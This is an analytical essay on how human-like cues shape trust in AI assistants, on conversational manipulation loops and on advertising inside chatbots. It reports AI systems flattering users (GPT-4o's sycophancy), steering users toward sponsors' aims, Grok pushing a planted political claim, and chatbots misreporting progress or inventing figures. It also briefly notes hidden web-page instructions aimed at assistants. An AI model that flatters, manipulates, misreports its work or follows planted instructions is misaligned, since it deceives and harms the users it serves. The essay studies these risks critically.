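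Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA had no such reason, but its users credited it with one, along with background knowledge and insight.

Some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that it was not human, while others knew it was a program. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it and after a few sentences asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he explained how the program worked. In a 1976 book, quoted in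 the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), he wrote that short exposure to ELIZA could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

That is a strong conclusion to draw from anecdotes. Weizenbaum told people trying DOCTOR to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role throughout, so some of their involvement was just cooperation. Archive drafts also indicate that he tidied up his most famous sample conversation before publishing it. The secretary's request doesn't show a delusion either. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think it understands them. The story does suggest that she was ready to type something personal into what she knew was a program, which is all the modern argument requires.

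### From social habits to trust

Critics of today's assistants make a more general claim, which has four steps:

1. Human-like cues, such as a voice or a name, lead people to apply social habits to a machine, even when they know it is one.
2. Those habits include confiding in the other party and giving it the benefit of the doubt.
3. The cues say nothing about whether the machine is accurate or loyal.
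4. People therefore come to trust the machine more without having gained any reason to.

For the first step of the argument, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, draw on research that began in the 1990s, in which people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them despite knowing they were machines. The Google DeepMind team describes this response as largely involuntary. People know more about people than about anything else, so they fall back on that knowledge when something behaves a little like a person. Later studies found that people behave more socially toward machines that give more human-like cues. If so, adding a voice and a memory to a chatbot should strengthen the response.

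The second step, that a more human manner leads people to confide more, does not always hold. Jiang (2024), in *Self-Disclosure to AI*, discusses BlabDroid, a project in which small, plain robots drew secrets out of strangers, often more easily than a person would have. Jiang's explanation is that machines seem neutral and unable to judge, so people may confide in them partly because they are unlike people. Akbulut and colleagues also cite evidence that human-like robots in healthcare can make patients ashamed and less willing to share important information. The best design for drawing out secrets may therefore be a machine that is human enough to talk to but mechanical enough that people don't feel embarrassed.

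All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Companies choose names and voices on purpose, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that a language model also picks up talk of feelings and experiences from the human writing it learns from. Preference tests could then strengthen such talk, just as they could strengthen a flattering tone. Some critics make the more serious allegation that makers will use the resulting trust to steer people, but whether the four steps are correct does not depend on motive.

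### What each cue is evidence of

The third step can be made precise. A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. In odds, the rule is

odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong).

Suppose an assistant is right 80 times in 100. If it sounds equally warm whether it is right or wrong, its warmth should not change the user's confidence. Now suppose it hesitates on 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. It will hesitate on eight right answers and eight wrong ones, so a user who hears a hesitation should lower her confidence from 80% to 50%. When she hears none, she can raise it to about 86%. Warmth and hesitation are equally human cues, but in this example only hesitation helps her judge whether an answer is right. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) recommends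 that designers look for cues that are "warranted" and "expensive", meaning roughly that they reflect real trustworthiness and are too hard to fake.

**Voice.** A human voice suggests that a person is speaking, and a fluent one suggests that the person knows the subject. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which people placed more emotional trust in realistic voices than in synthetic ones, and judged fluent assistants to be more intelligent and competent. Fluency is a fair sign of knowledge in people, because most of us stumble when we talk about things we don't understand. A lack of knowledge doesn't make speech models stumble, and Advanced Voice Mode was fluent despite its poor science scores.

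GPT-4o could answer speech in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average, about the pace of human conversation. A person who answers a hard question that fast probably knew the answer already, but an assistant's speed mainly reflects its hardware and design. GPT-Live, for example, can start talking before its backend has found anything.

Slow replies can also mislead users. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, object to chatbots that reveal a reply phrase by phrase because, they argue, the whole reply usually exists almost at once and the display only imitates thought. This is partly mistaken, since language models produce text piece by piece and the gradual display often shows text as the model generates it. But software can also add a delay for effect, and users can't tell the difference.

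A woman booking a dentist's appointment might mention that she reacts badly to a particular anaesthetic, and the assistant might say "mhmm". This backchannel, a short sound that listeners make while someone else is talking, suggests that the assistant has taken in what she said. It is some evidence that her speech reached the voice model and that the model predicted she had more to say, which makes it better evidence than ELIZA's "Please go on". But a different model will make the booking, and that model may not have received anything yet. The clinic will find out about the anaesthetic only if the later request includes it. A receptionist's "mhmm" is weak evidence too, although the receptionist also writes down the booking. The woman would learn far more if the assistant read the booking back to her, including the anaesthetic, after the clinic's system had accepted it.

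A friend who remembers to ask about your bad knee shows that he listened and probably that he cares, because remembering takes effort and people forget what doesn't matter to them. An assistant needs only a stored note to ask the same question. Its question is evidence of one kind of competence, since advice that takes the knee into account is likely to be better. But it isn't evidence of loyalty, since a good salesman also keeps notes on his customers' families.

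**Apparent emotion.** ELIZA's script included the line "I am sorry to hear you are", which the program completed with the word that had triggered it, such as "sad" or "depressed". Modern models are much better at recognizing distress, so a sympathetic reply is some evidence that the system has detected it. But the reply also seems to show concern, which would be a reason to expect loyalty. People find it hard to keep up sympathy without some feeling behind it, whereas a model can produce it for every user as easily as any other reply. Bhat and Long report that the companion apps Character.AI and Replika sometimes responded to talk of violence as warmly as they did to loneliness.

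**A face or mascot.** In studies of robots, people like and trust human-looking ones more and consider them more intelligent. Nearly human faces can repel people, but a plush mascot like the one Meta uses for Muse largely avoids this risk. Of the six cues, this one has the least to do with how the assistant works. Meta could replace the model without changing the mascot, and an avatar that a user designs herself reflects only her own taste.

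The critics therefore slightly overstate the third step. Some of the six cues show that the assistant heard, noticed or stored something, but none, as products now use them, shows that the answer is right or whose interests it serves.

### OpenAI's warning in 2024

OpenAI raised much of this argument itself in its *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024. The card covered the model that gave ChatGPT its first direct speech, and included a section on emotional reliance and anthropomorphization, which means treating a nonhuman thing as human. OpenAI warned that false statements in a human-like voice might lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust". It added that a system that completes tasks and remembers details is a compelling product and could also foster dependence.

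During early testing, OpenAI saw users address the model in ways that might indicate a bond, for example "This is our last day together." It said these cases seemed benign but needed longer study. They are weak evidence, because OpenAI gave no count and a tester whose access was about to end could have typed that sentence as a joke. The company also noted that people who get used to interrupting a model whenever they like might start doing the same to each other.

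The source of the warning is more interesting than its data, because OpenAI was describing a risk in features it was about to sell. More than a year later, in October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added emotional reliance to the company's baseline safety evaluations, with a test of whether the model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

### When trust is justified

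Critics who call trust unearned need to explain what would earn it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that it takes competence and alignment. Alignment here means fitting the user's values and interests, which is close to loyalty. The assistant must be able to do its job and must serve the user. Its developers must have the skill to build it, and the motives and commitments to keep it on the user's side. The paper's example of failed alignment is a holiday assistant that favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access, which matches the case of the clinic that pays for referrals.

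They also distinguish trust that is in fact well placed from trust that is reasonable given what the user knows. Someone who trusts an honest assistant because she likes its voice is right only by luck, because she would have trusted a dishonest one with the same voice. Trust can therefore be unearned even when the assistant deserves it. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) argue that a trustworthy system must be competent, respond to the morally important facts, and publicly provide evidence that it does both. By this standard, an assistant that takes no commissions would not be trustworthy until somebody could check that it takes none.

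Other philosophers argue that the whole discussion rests on a confusion, because people can rely on a machine such as a lift, but only someone with motives can be trusted or can betray. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis conclude in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that talk of trust in voice assistants is misplaced. Manzini and colleagues reply that a user can trust the company through its product, and that people experience these relationships as trust, whatever philosophers call them, and are open to harm as a result. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because if trust in a machine is always a mistake, a design that invites it is worse than critics say.

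In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and others ask what makes a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate. They borrow four values from human relationships: benefit, flourishing (room for personal growth), autonomy and care. These set a minimum and leave people free to decide what they want from an assistant beyond that.

An assistant could be accurate and loyal and still fail this test. If it agrees with its user about everything that has no checkable answer, she may lose the habit of questioning herself. If it tells her "I missed you", she may find it hard to leave, and a decision to stay out of guilt or longing isn't fully her own. She has no similar influence over the assistant, because her disappointment or loss of respect doesn't affect software. The responsibility for care falls mainly on the company. When the maker of Replika removed some features, users said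 they felt as if they had lost a best friend. A company that lets people depend on its product that much has some duty not to change it carelessly, even if all the product's answers were true.

Bhat and Long distinguish emotional plausibility, the illusion that a system understands how the user feels, from emotional truth, the user's recognition that it has no feelings. When emotional plausibility exceeds emotional truth, they call the result "affective misinformation". One of them tested six chatbots with ten prompts each and found that warm, affirming language was normal across the six. For example, Claude told a user who said she was lonely, "I'm here for you."

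The distinction is useful because it lets us identify something false in a conversation even when every factual statement in it is correct. But Bhat and Long also report that people feel understood by chatbots even when they know the chatbots are machines. Under this definition, those people already have emotional truth, so nothing has misled them. To cover such cases, the definition would have to require that users also have this fact in mind when it matters, for example when deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice.

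### Enjoying the manner without believing it

The argument is weakest at that gap between knowing and acting. People cry at films without acting as if the events were real, and they may likewise enjoy a charming assistant without believing it any more. *Servant by default?* (2023) surveyed 729 frequent users of conversational AI such as Amazon's Alexa. They saw the relationship more as one between master and assistant, or as an exchange, than as companionship. This is evidence against the idea that users mistake a speaker for a friend, but weaker evidence against the argument as a whole, because Alexa's conversation in 2023 was stiff by today's standards and because masters have often trusted their servants far too much.

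A friendly manner might also help users. Manzini and colleagues describe an AI tutor whose friendliness makes a pupil more willing to work on her calculus without misleading her about what it can do. Too little trust also causes problems. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), doctors using an AI to help with diagnoses rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

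Suppose the two comparisons divide the cases in the same way, and the AI is right in 80 cases of 100. Doctors with little trust would accept about 26 correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, while doctors with more trust would accept 48 correct ones and five wrong ones. The more trusting doctors would do much better overall, whether their trust came from the AI's record or from its pleasant voice. This is awkward for the critics, because trust without grounds can still lead to better decisions.

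However, extra trust helps only when the tool is accurate enough. If the AI were right in 30 cases of 100, the same rise in trust would add about eight correct diagnoses and 13 wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is about 39% if both kinds of error do equal harm, and higher if accepting a wrong diagnosis is worse than missing a correct one. Users can't tell from a friendly voice whether an assistant is above that level. The figures also cover only competence, and extra trust in a disloyal assistant has no such benefit. Nor do they show that the assistant's manner caused the trust, which is a question for experiments on voice and dependence.

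Critics also reply that people respond to human-like design even when they know better. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They argue that fluent, responsive language gives an impression of a mind, and that knowing a computer produced it may not be enough to stop people responding accordingly. They add that better models could make this worse, because a modern assistant may never break that impression, whereas ELIZA did so within minutes.

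The comparison with illusions also suggests that a persistent impression does harm only if people act on it. Two lines in a drawing can still look unequal after you have measured them, but a carpenter who knows about the illusion uses a ruler and cuts the shelf correctly. With assistants, though, checking takes the time that users hoped to save, and users often have no ready way to check an assistant's loyalty.

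In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Michal Luria (2025), a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that laws requiring chatbots to say they aren't human will not do much, because most people already know. She wants companies to remove the pretence instead. A companion app can comfort someone without claiming "I also feel that way sometimes", and an assistant doesn't need a well-timed "hmm". She argues that removing these features need not make the products less useful. That seems right for claims to feelings, and the tutor could be friendly without them. It is less clear for the "hmm", since a caller who hears nothing may think the line has gone dead. A soft tone could reassure the caller just as well, and she would be less likely to mistake it for agreement.

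## The argument that a trusted assistant can be used to steer its user

Unearned trust is most dangerous when somebody can profit from it. *The Manipulation Problem*, a short workshop paper by Louis Rosenberg (2023), a computer scientist and the founder of Unanimous AI, describes an assistant that makes a point, watches how the user reacts, adjusts its approach and tries again. Rosenberg remarks that people usually just call this a conversation, but he worries about conversations in which the assistant pursues an aim that the user doesn't know about.

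Rosenberg compares the process to a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the controller turns the heat up or down until the two match. In his version, the user replaces the room, and the objective of "a third party such as a corporate sponsor or state actor" replaces the chosen temperature. The assistant reads the user's words, tone of voice and face, and changes its arguments until she does what the third party wants.

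The assistant would also record what had persuaded its user before, such as facts, emotional appeals or hints about her insecurities. Rosenberg compares social media advertising to buckshot fired at a crowd, and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles.

Human salespeople already read their customers and adapt, but Rosenberg argues that software could see more than they do, including fleeting expressions, faint changes in skin colour and pupil size. In *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* (2025), he adds that a customer can usually sense what a human seller is after, but can read nothing from a simulated smile. He also expects people to stop questioning an assistant once they believe it is cleverer than they are. In *AIs are not Jobs-ian bicycles of the mind* (January 2026), he calls wearable assistants prosthetics rather than tools. He argues that someone with a helpful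 voice in her ear, unlike a cyclist, may not know who is steering.

Rosenberg has a professional interest in the subject. He was chief executive of Unanimous AI when he wrote the early articles and is now its chief scientist, and his 2023 paper cites his own 2005 patent application for "conversational advertising". The paper contains no experiment of his own, and he wrote it when ChatGPT handled only text and carried no advertising. His evidence that AI can be strategic is DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego. Stratego is very different from selling because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play as many practice games as its developers want. But a company that hosts millions of sales conversations, and can see which ones end in a purchase, has some of the same opportunity to practise.

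At least one of his forecasts was premature. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AI agents would become a new form of targeted media that year, but OpenAI did not begin testing something similar until September 2026.

### The loop, step by step

The argument is easier to assess if each part of the loop has a symbol.

1. The target *g* is the outcome somebody wants, such as a booking at a particular clinic.
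2. The estimate *b*ₜ(*x*) is the probability the assistant gives, at turn *t*, to each possible state *x* of the user, such as "afraid of pain" or "short of time".
3. The assistant chooses the message *m*ₜ most likely to reach the target, which is the *m* that maximizes Σₓ *b*ₜ(*x*) P(*g* | *x*, *m*).
4. It observes a reaction *o*ₜ, which may be words, a tone of voice or an expression.
5. It updates the estimate by Bayes' rule, so that *b*ₜ₊₁(*x*) is proportional to P(*o*ₜ | *x*, *m*ₜ) *b*ₜ(*x*), and goes back to step 3.

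A language model that carries on a sales conversation well does something like all of these at once, though it need not contain them as separate parts. The scheme is simpler than real selling because it treats the user's concerns as fixed and looks only one message ahead. A patient seller would spend the first few turns asking friendly questions, which don't persuade the user but improve the estimate. Even this simple loop is much harder to run than a thermostat's, because a thermostat can measure the temperature directly and heat always warms the room.

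In an invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant for a dentist, and it tries to send them to a clinic that pays for referrals. Half care most about convenience and half are afraid of pain. An argument that fits a user's concern persuades 30% of users, and one that doesn't persuades 10%. If the assistant gives everyone the same argument about convenience, it persuades 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second.

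That leaves 350 users who care about convenience and 450 who fear pain. If the assistant now tells all of them that the clinic is gentle, it wins over another 35 of the first group and 135 of the second, or 170 in total. Suppose instead that it first listens to how they respond to the opening message, and that 80% of those who fear pain sound hesitant, compared with 20% of the others. Of the 430 hesitant users, 360 fear pain, so hearing hesitation lets the assistant raise its estimate that a user fears pain from 56% to 84%. It then talks to the hesitant users about gentleness, which wins over 115, and gives the rest a new argument about convenience, which wins over 93, for a total of 208.

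| Approach | Users persuaded, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One message for everybody | 200 |
| Two messages, in the same order for everybody | 370 |
| Second message chosen from the user's reaction | 408 |
| The same, if the assistant never misreads a reaction | 440 |

The adaptive assistant wins over twice as many people as the single message, but most of the gain comes from asking twice. Listening wins over only 38 more people than a fixed script would. It matters more when people's concerns vary more. With five equally common concerns instead of two, a second scripted message would win over 122 people, and identifying each person's concern perfectly would add another 136. Rosenberg's missile is therefore more fairly compared to a persistent salesman with a good script than to a single advertisement.

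Several of the example's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that a second argument is as effective as the first, although people who have already refused are probably harder to persuade and some will be annoyed. If the second argument were half as effective, the script would persuade 285 people and the adaptive assistant 304. The example also assumes that nobody hangs up and that nobody who agrees cancels the next morning. And it assumes that the assistant is right to interpret a hesitation as fear, when the user might have paused for another reason, such as looking for her diary.

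That last assumption is Rosenberg's most ambitious claim. A camera can show that the user is uneasy, but not whether the price, the drill or a passing dog caused it. Her words will often be more useful, since people tend to say what is bothering them when a friendly voice asks. The argument therefore depends less on the microphone and camera than he supposes, and more on the user's willingness to confide.

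The example assumes that a tailored argument is three times as effective as a good general one, which experiments would have to test. It also assumes that users don't know about the clinic's payment. If they did, many would presumably discount both messages.

An agent can also steer a user without persuading her, as when Muse chooses a kettle and pays for it on her behalf. MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026) reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang said in October that the company had trained its Muse Wonder model to try other approaches when it meets an obstacle "instead of stalling and then checking back in with the user". This is useful when a website crashes, but it also gives the user fewer chances to ask why the agent chose a particular shop.

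### Who might set the aim

The maker of an assistant is best placed to give it an aim, because the maker controls its training and standing instructions. The maker could have the assistant recommend the company's own services, or dwell on what a user would lose by cancelling. An employer could also steer its staff through an assistant it supplies to them. A 2023 essay published by Imagining the Digital Future describes a workplace helper that improves people's concentration while subtly encouraging them to work long hours and reject unions. Such a helper would do its official job well, so its usefulness would give staff no reason for suspicion.

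An advertiser has to go through the assistant's maker, which can refuse the money or set terms. Because the advertiser wants sales, it leaves evidence in contracts, payments and products that come up suspiciously often. A government might instead want users to believe something, or just want the assistant to stay silent on some subject. Unlike an advertiser, it can compel the maker to cooperate, and it may also be able to forbid the maker to tell anyone. An intruder, who needs nobody's agreement, might break into the company's systems or hide instructions in a web page in the hope that an assistant reading it will follow them.

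Jacob Erickson's *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) describes the situation these cases share, in which an assistant seems to support its user while serving someone else. The harms it covers include covert advertising and political propaganda. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often either happens, but it explains why a trusted assistant is more useful to a propagandist than a billboard, since people know that whoever put up the billboard wants something from them.

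On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting replies to people on the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Some of them had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's salary. xAI soon said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI did not name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

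The episode shows how little work it takes to give an assistant an aim. A small edit affected many conversations at once, and xAI's review failed to stop it. However, the episode is poor evidence for the feedback argument, because Grok did not study users' reactions or adapt to them. Users noticed within hours because Grok brought up South Africa when they asked about baseball. If someone with the same access had told Grok to make the claim only when users asked about South Africa, the edit might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

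Steering can also arise when nobody wants it, as when training on users' approval teaches a model to flatter them. The loop then runs across millions of training conversations instead of within one, with approval as the target *g*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model could learn to pressure users in the same way. If users tend to stay when asked "Are you leaving already?", a model trained for longer conversations will learn to ask that question.

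Tech Policy Press' *Advertising Is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster* raises a mixed case, in which a company rewards an assistant for sales and the assistant learns by trial and error that gentle steering produces them. The company chose the goal but not the method, so its written instructions would contain no order to manipulate anyone. An investigator would have to look at what the training rewarded and then test how the assistant behaves.

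### Advertising in assistants at the end of 2026

ChatGPT has carried advertising since 9 February 2026, starting in the United States. By 21 October, the ads had spread to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages and fewer features.

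OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see people's chats. The ads run on separate systems from the chat model, which can't see them by default. OpenAI labels each ad and puts it below the answer. It excludes ads from chats about health, mental health or politics, and accepts no political advertising. If OpenAI keeps to these rules, advertisers can't influence the answers, which rules out the covert selling that critics fear most.

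OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains that the system chooses ads using the context and intent of the conversation. If the user has left personalization on, it also uses signals from the rest of her ChatGPT history, such as past chats and memories. Eligible ads compete in an auction that considers relevance as well as price, and advertisers can ask the system to favour outcomes such as purchases. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the user's intent over several turns. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a conversation reveals more than a search query does, because people explain themselves at length and refine what they want as they go.

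So ChatGPT's advertising already has a target, an estimate of the user, a choice of message and a measured reaction, but its ads have not been able to answer a user's objections. On 16 September, OpenAI started testing ads that can reply, working with a few American advertisers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls the format Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can begin a conversation with an agent that represents the business, tell it what matters to her and ask questions. OpenAI labels the conversation and keeps it separate from both ChatGPT's own answers and the chat the user came from, according to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*.

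Before the launch, Juozas Kaziukėnas found the tools for building such agents in some customers' advertising software. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026), he reported that an advertiser could write the agent's instructions, connect it to a list of products and have it collect customers' details through a form. The South Korean reporter 최 (2026) wrote in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI is also introducing ads whose wording adjusts to the conversation.

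A Sponsored Agent fits Rosenberg's description in several respects, since a paying third party sets its aim and it can answer each objection as the user raises it. It differs in that the user knows who is paying and has chosen to talk to it. The label protects her, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the agent appears inside an app she may have consulted about her marriage, and some of her trust in ChatGPT could carry over to the seller.

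OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access. In March, its page *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported that ads had shown no effect on measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Even steady trust would not show that the ads are harmless, since users can't react to steering they don't notice. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* reports that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. Some of those customers may have been about to buy anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the ads influenced them.

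OpenAI's advertising has not clearly reached spoken conversation or agents. The company's help page lists two places for ads, below a response and, in a test, beside an image while ChatGPT generates it. Neither is part of a spoken answer. Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, come with ad-free plans, so the people with the most capable agents see no ads and those who pay least see the most.

Meta's newest product, Muse, carries no ads, but Meta expects to take commissions from businesses on what people buy through it, and the average purchase is already about $200, according to InternetUA's *Meta хоче заробляти на ШІ більше, ніж на Facebook та Instagram* (2026), which relays press coverage of Meta's October results. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, four such purchases a month would bring in $24, more than the cheaper subscription. A commission is harder to see than an ad because it doesn't appear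 on the screen. Meta also announced in October 2025 that it would use what people tell its older assistant, Meta AI, by text or voice, to choose the ads they see on its other apps.

Google has tested ads in its chatbot's answers, according to Tech Policy Press. Musk has said Grok will carry ads too, reasoning that when a user is trying to solve a problem, "advertising the specific solution would be ideal at that point". An ad is most useful then, but that is also when the user is least able to tell it from advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was staying out of consumer advertising as of May, according to AESOP Academy (2026).

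### Rosenberg's proposed ban

Rosenberg has proposed stricter rules over time. In 2023 he wanted regulators to stop platforms from "closing the loop" around users to persuade them, for instance by barring platforms from tracking emotional reactions in a user's voice or face. In his 2024 article for VentureBeat, he called for a ban, or very strict limits, on interactive conversational advertising, which he considers a "gateway drug" to propaganda delivered the same way. In 2025 he added that agents should state their objectives at the start and should not have personal data that could help them sway a user, although he wrote that he dislikes overly aggressive regulation.

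His 2026 version would forbid assistants from using a closed loop to talk a user into anything she has not explicitly asked for help with. Even when she has asked, he would allow such loops only in medicine, health and education, case by case and with her consent. He would also require assistants to tell users whenever they spoke for a sponsor, but writes that, "even better, conversational advertising should be outlawed entirely". A Sponsored Agent that keeps its label would satisfy the disclosure rule, but the full ban would prohibit it.

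The ban is hard to define because the loop is, as Rosenberg himself says, a conversation. Suppose a customer says she lives in a small flat, and the shop's agent suggests a quieter washing machine. The agent has adjusted its message to her reaction in order to sell, but it has also helped her in a way a static ad could not. A rule would have to distinguish answering her from manipulating her, and a regulator may not be able to tell from a transcript which took place. It might be easier to regulate what the company optimizes for, since an agent that answers from a product list is different from one its maker has tuned, over thousands of conversations, to say whatever closes the sale.

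Opponents can also ask for proof of harm. The Rathenau Institute's *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation* reports that experts disagree about whether the law should address the manipulative act or its consequences, and that even potential damage is difficult to prove. For example, a customer who bought a washing machine she didn't need may be happy with it. Rosenberg's approach of banning the method doesn't require anyone to trace the damage, but it also forbids uses of the method that cause none.

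Diplomatic Courier's *The Threat of Persuasive AI* points out that people can evade labelling by copying text from a labelled AI system into an email, where the label disappears. A ban on advertising would restrict advertisers, but it would not prevent steering by a maker that favours its own services, a government, an intruder or a model that has learned to flatter. It could also push companies from visible ads towards commissions that users can't see. To be of much use, the ban would have to cover any payment that depends on what the assistant recommends.

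A ban on conversational ads would threaten free access less than it first appears, because most of ChatGPT's advertising consists of labelled boxes below the answers, which the ban would allow. OpenAI was still testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in September, so it can't yet depend on them for much of its income.

The narrowest measure Rosenberg has suggested, a 2023 idea to bar platforms from tracking emotional reactions in the voice or face, is also the easiest to defend. Honest businesses would lose little, because a seller can explain a washing machine without analysing the customer's voice for signs of weakness. But this ban would not cover what the customer says. Rosenberg's *Worried About AI* also proposes barring AI systems from using people's verbal reactions to persuade them. That is much harder to ask of a seller, who can hardly answer a customer while ignoring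 what she says.

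## The argument that the danger is overstated

Rosenberg's proposals assume that people who talk to an assistant are fairly easy to steer. Sceptics argue that users already allow for an assistant's mistakes, that researchers have used medical terms for ordinary habits, and that an assistant gets few chances to change anyone's mind about something important. Few writers hold all three views, and some of the evidence for them comes from researchers who have their own worries about AI.

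### Weighing gains against errors

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, suggest that many regular users do not fit the critics' account, in which a charming assistant leads people to believe it too readily. The team, from Google and the consultancy Gemic, studied 51 people who used AI chatbots every day: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40 of them. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded short videos about three AI experiences they found noteworthy, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. The researchers also talked to a friend or relative of four participants in each country, which gave them some check on the participants' own accounts.

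Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, or feeling more able to shape their own lives. Liam (the names are pseudonyms) didn't know what to call a part of his broken door, so he used a photo to show ChatGPT what he meant. Koh used AI to learn about autism services for his son and to judge whether clinicians knew their subject. Others said AI helped them think clearly or handle their emotions.

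Errors did little to discourage these people. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she credited AI with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, asked for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that the chatbot had made up a key figure. He said his trust couldn't be broken because he "never had it in the first place."

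Beacock and colleagues conclude that participants were weighing the benefits against the harm an error might do, more than they were deciding whether to trust the assistant. Teddy, a salesman, said he would take the risk if an error was unlikely and wouldn't do much damage. This finding fits poorly with older theories of automation, in which good performance builds trust and failures destroy it. It is a weaker challenge to the idea of over-trust, because Teddy's rule is a way of deciding how much to trust an assistant, and he can still misjudge how likely or damaging an error would be.

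Suppose an assistant saves a user 15 minutes on each of 100 tasks, or 25 hours in all. She notices six errors, which take an hour each to fix, so she thinks she is 19 hours ahead. She would be foolish to give up the assistant over any one of those errors. But if she missed six more, and each took four hours to fix because nobody caught it in time, she is five hours behind and still thinks she is 19 ahead. Dagmar, a lawyer in the Berlin group, said that AI can present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Users like her know the general risk but can't tell which answers to discount, and they would never count a hotel recommendation that somebody paid for among the errors.

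The finding is also limited because the study recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up chatbots after a disaster like Rhonda's. It therefore shows that some people carry on after serious errors, but not how common that is. The gains are participants' own estimates. One woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay, and she may be right, but an interview can't separate its effect from that of another year's experience. The researchers acknowledge that their small sample of early adopters isn't representative, and that some of the gains may be illusory or may leave people without skills they will need later. Google, which sells a rival to ChatGPT, funded the work, though the paper also reports unfavourable views, such as one user's fear of "getting dumb".

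Critics can also cite its findings in reply, because participants did not all use equally good judgment. Those with unstable lives used AI for more parts of their lives, including the most sensitive ones, and reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family. She called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used AI mostly for paperwork. Lila, who had long doubted herself, repeatedly revised work emails because she assumed that anything ChatGPT wrote was better than her own version.

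For Angela, the benefits of trusting the chatbot may have outweighed the risks. She credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner, which would be large benefits for someone with so little support. But she also had fewer people around her who might have told her when the chatbot was wrong.

### What counts as attachment or addiction

Sceptics also object to the vocabulary. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined whether the results of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots met strict psychological definitions.

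In classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Heavy use counts as addiction only if the person loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or keeps it up despite real harm. A woman who chats with her assistant every evening because she enjoys it meets neither definition. If she turned to it first whenever she was upset, felt bolder for having it, and was miserable when the service went down, there would be a fair case that she was attached to it. A case for addiction would still need something more, such as failed attempts to cut down or neglecting her job to chat.

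The review found that the 12 studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction, and that people's involvement varies widely. One of the 12 was a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is part of what people get from an attachment figure, but it isn't enough to show attachment.

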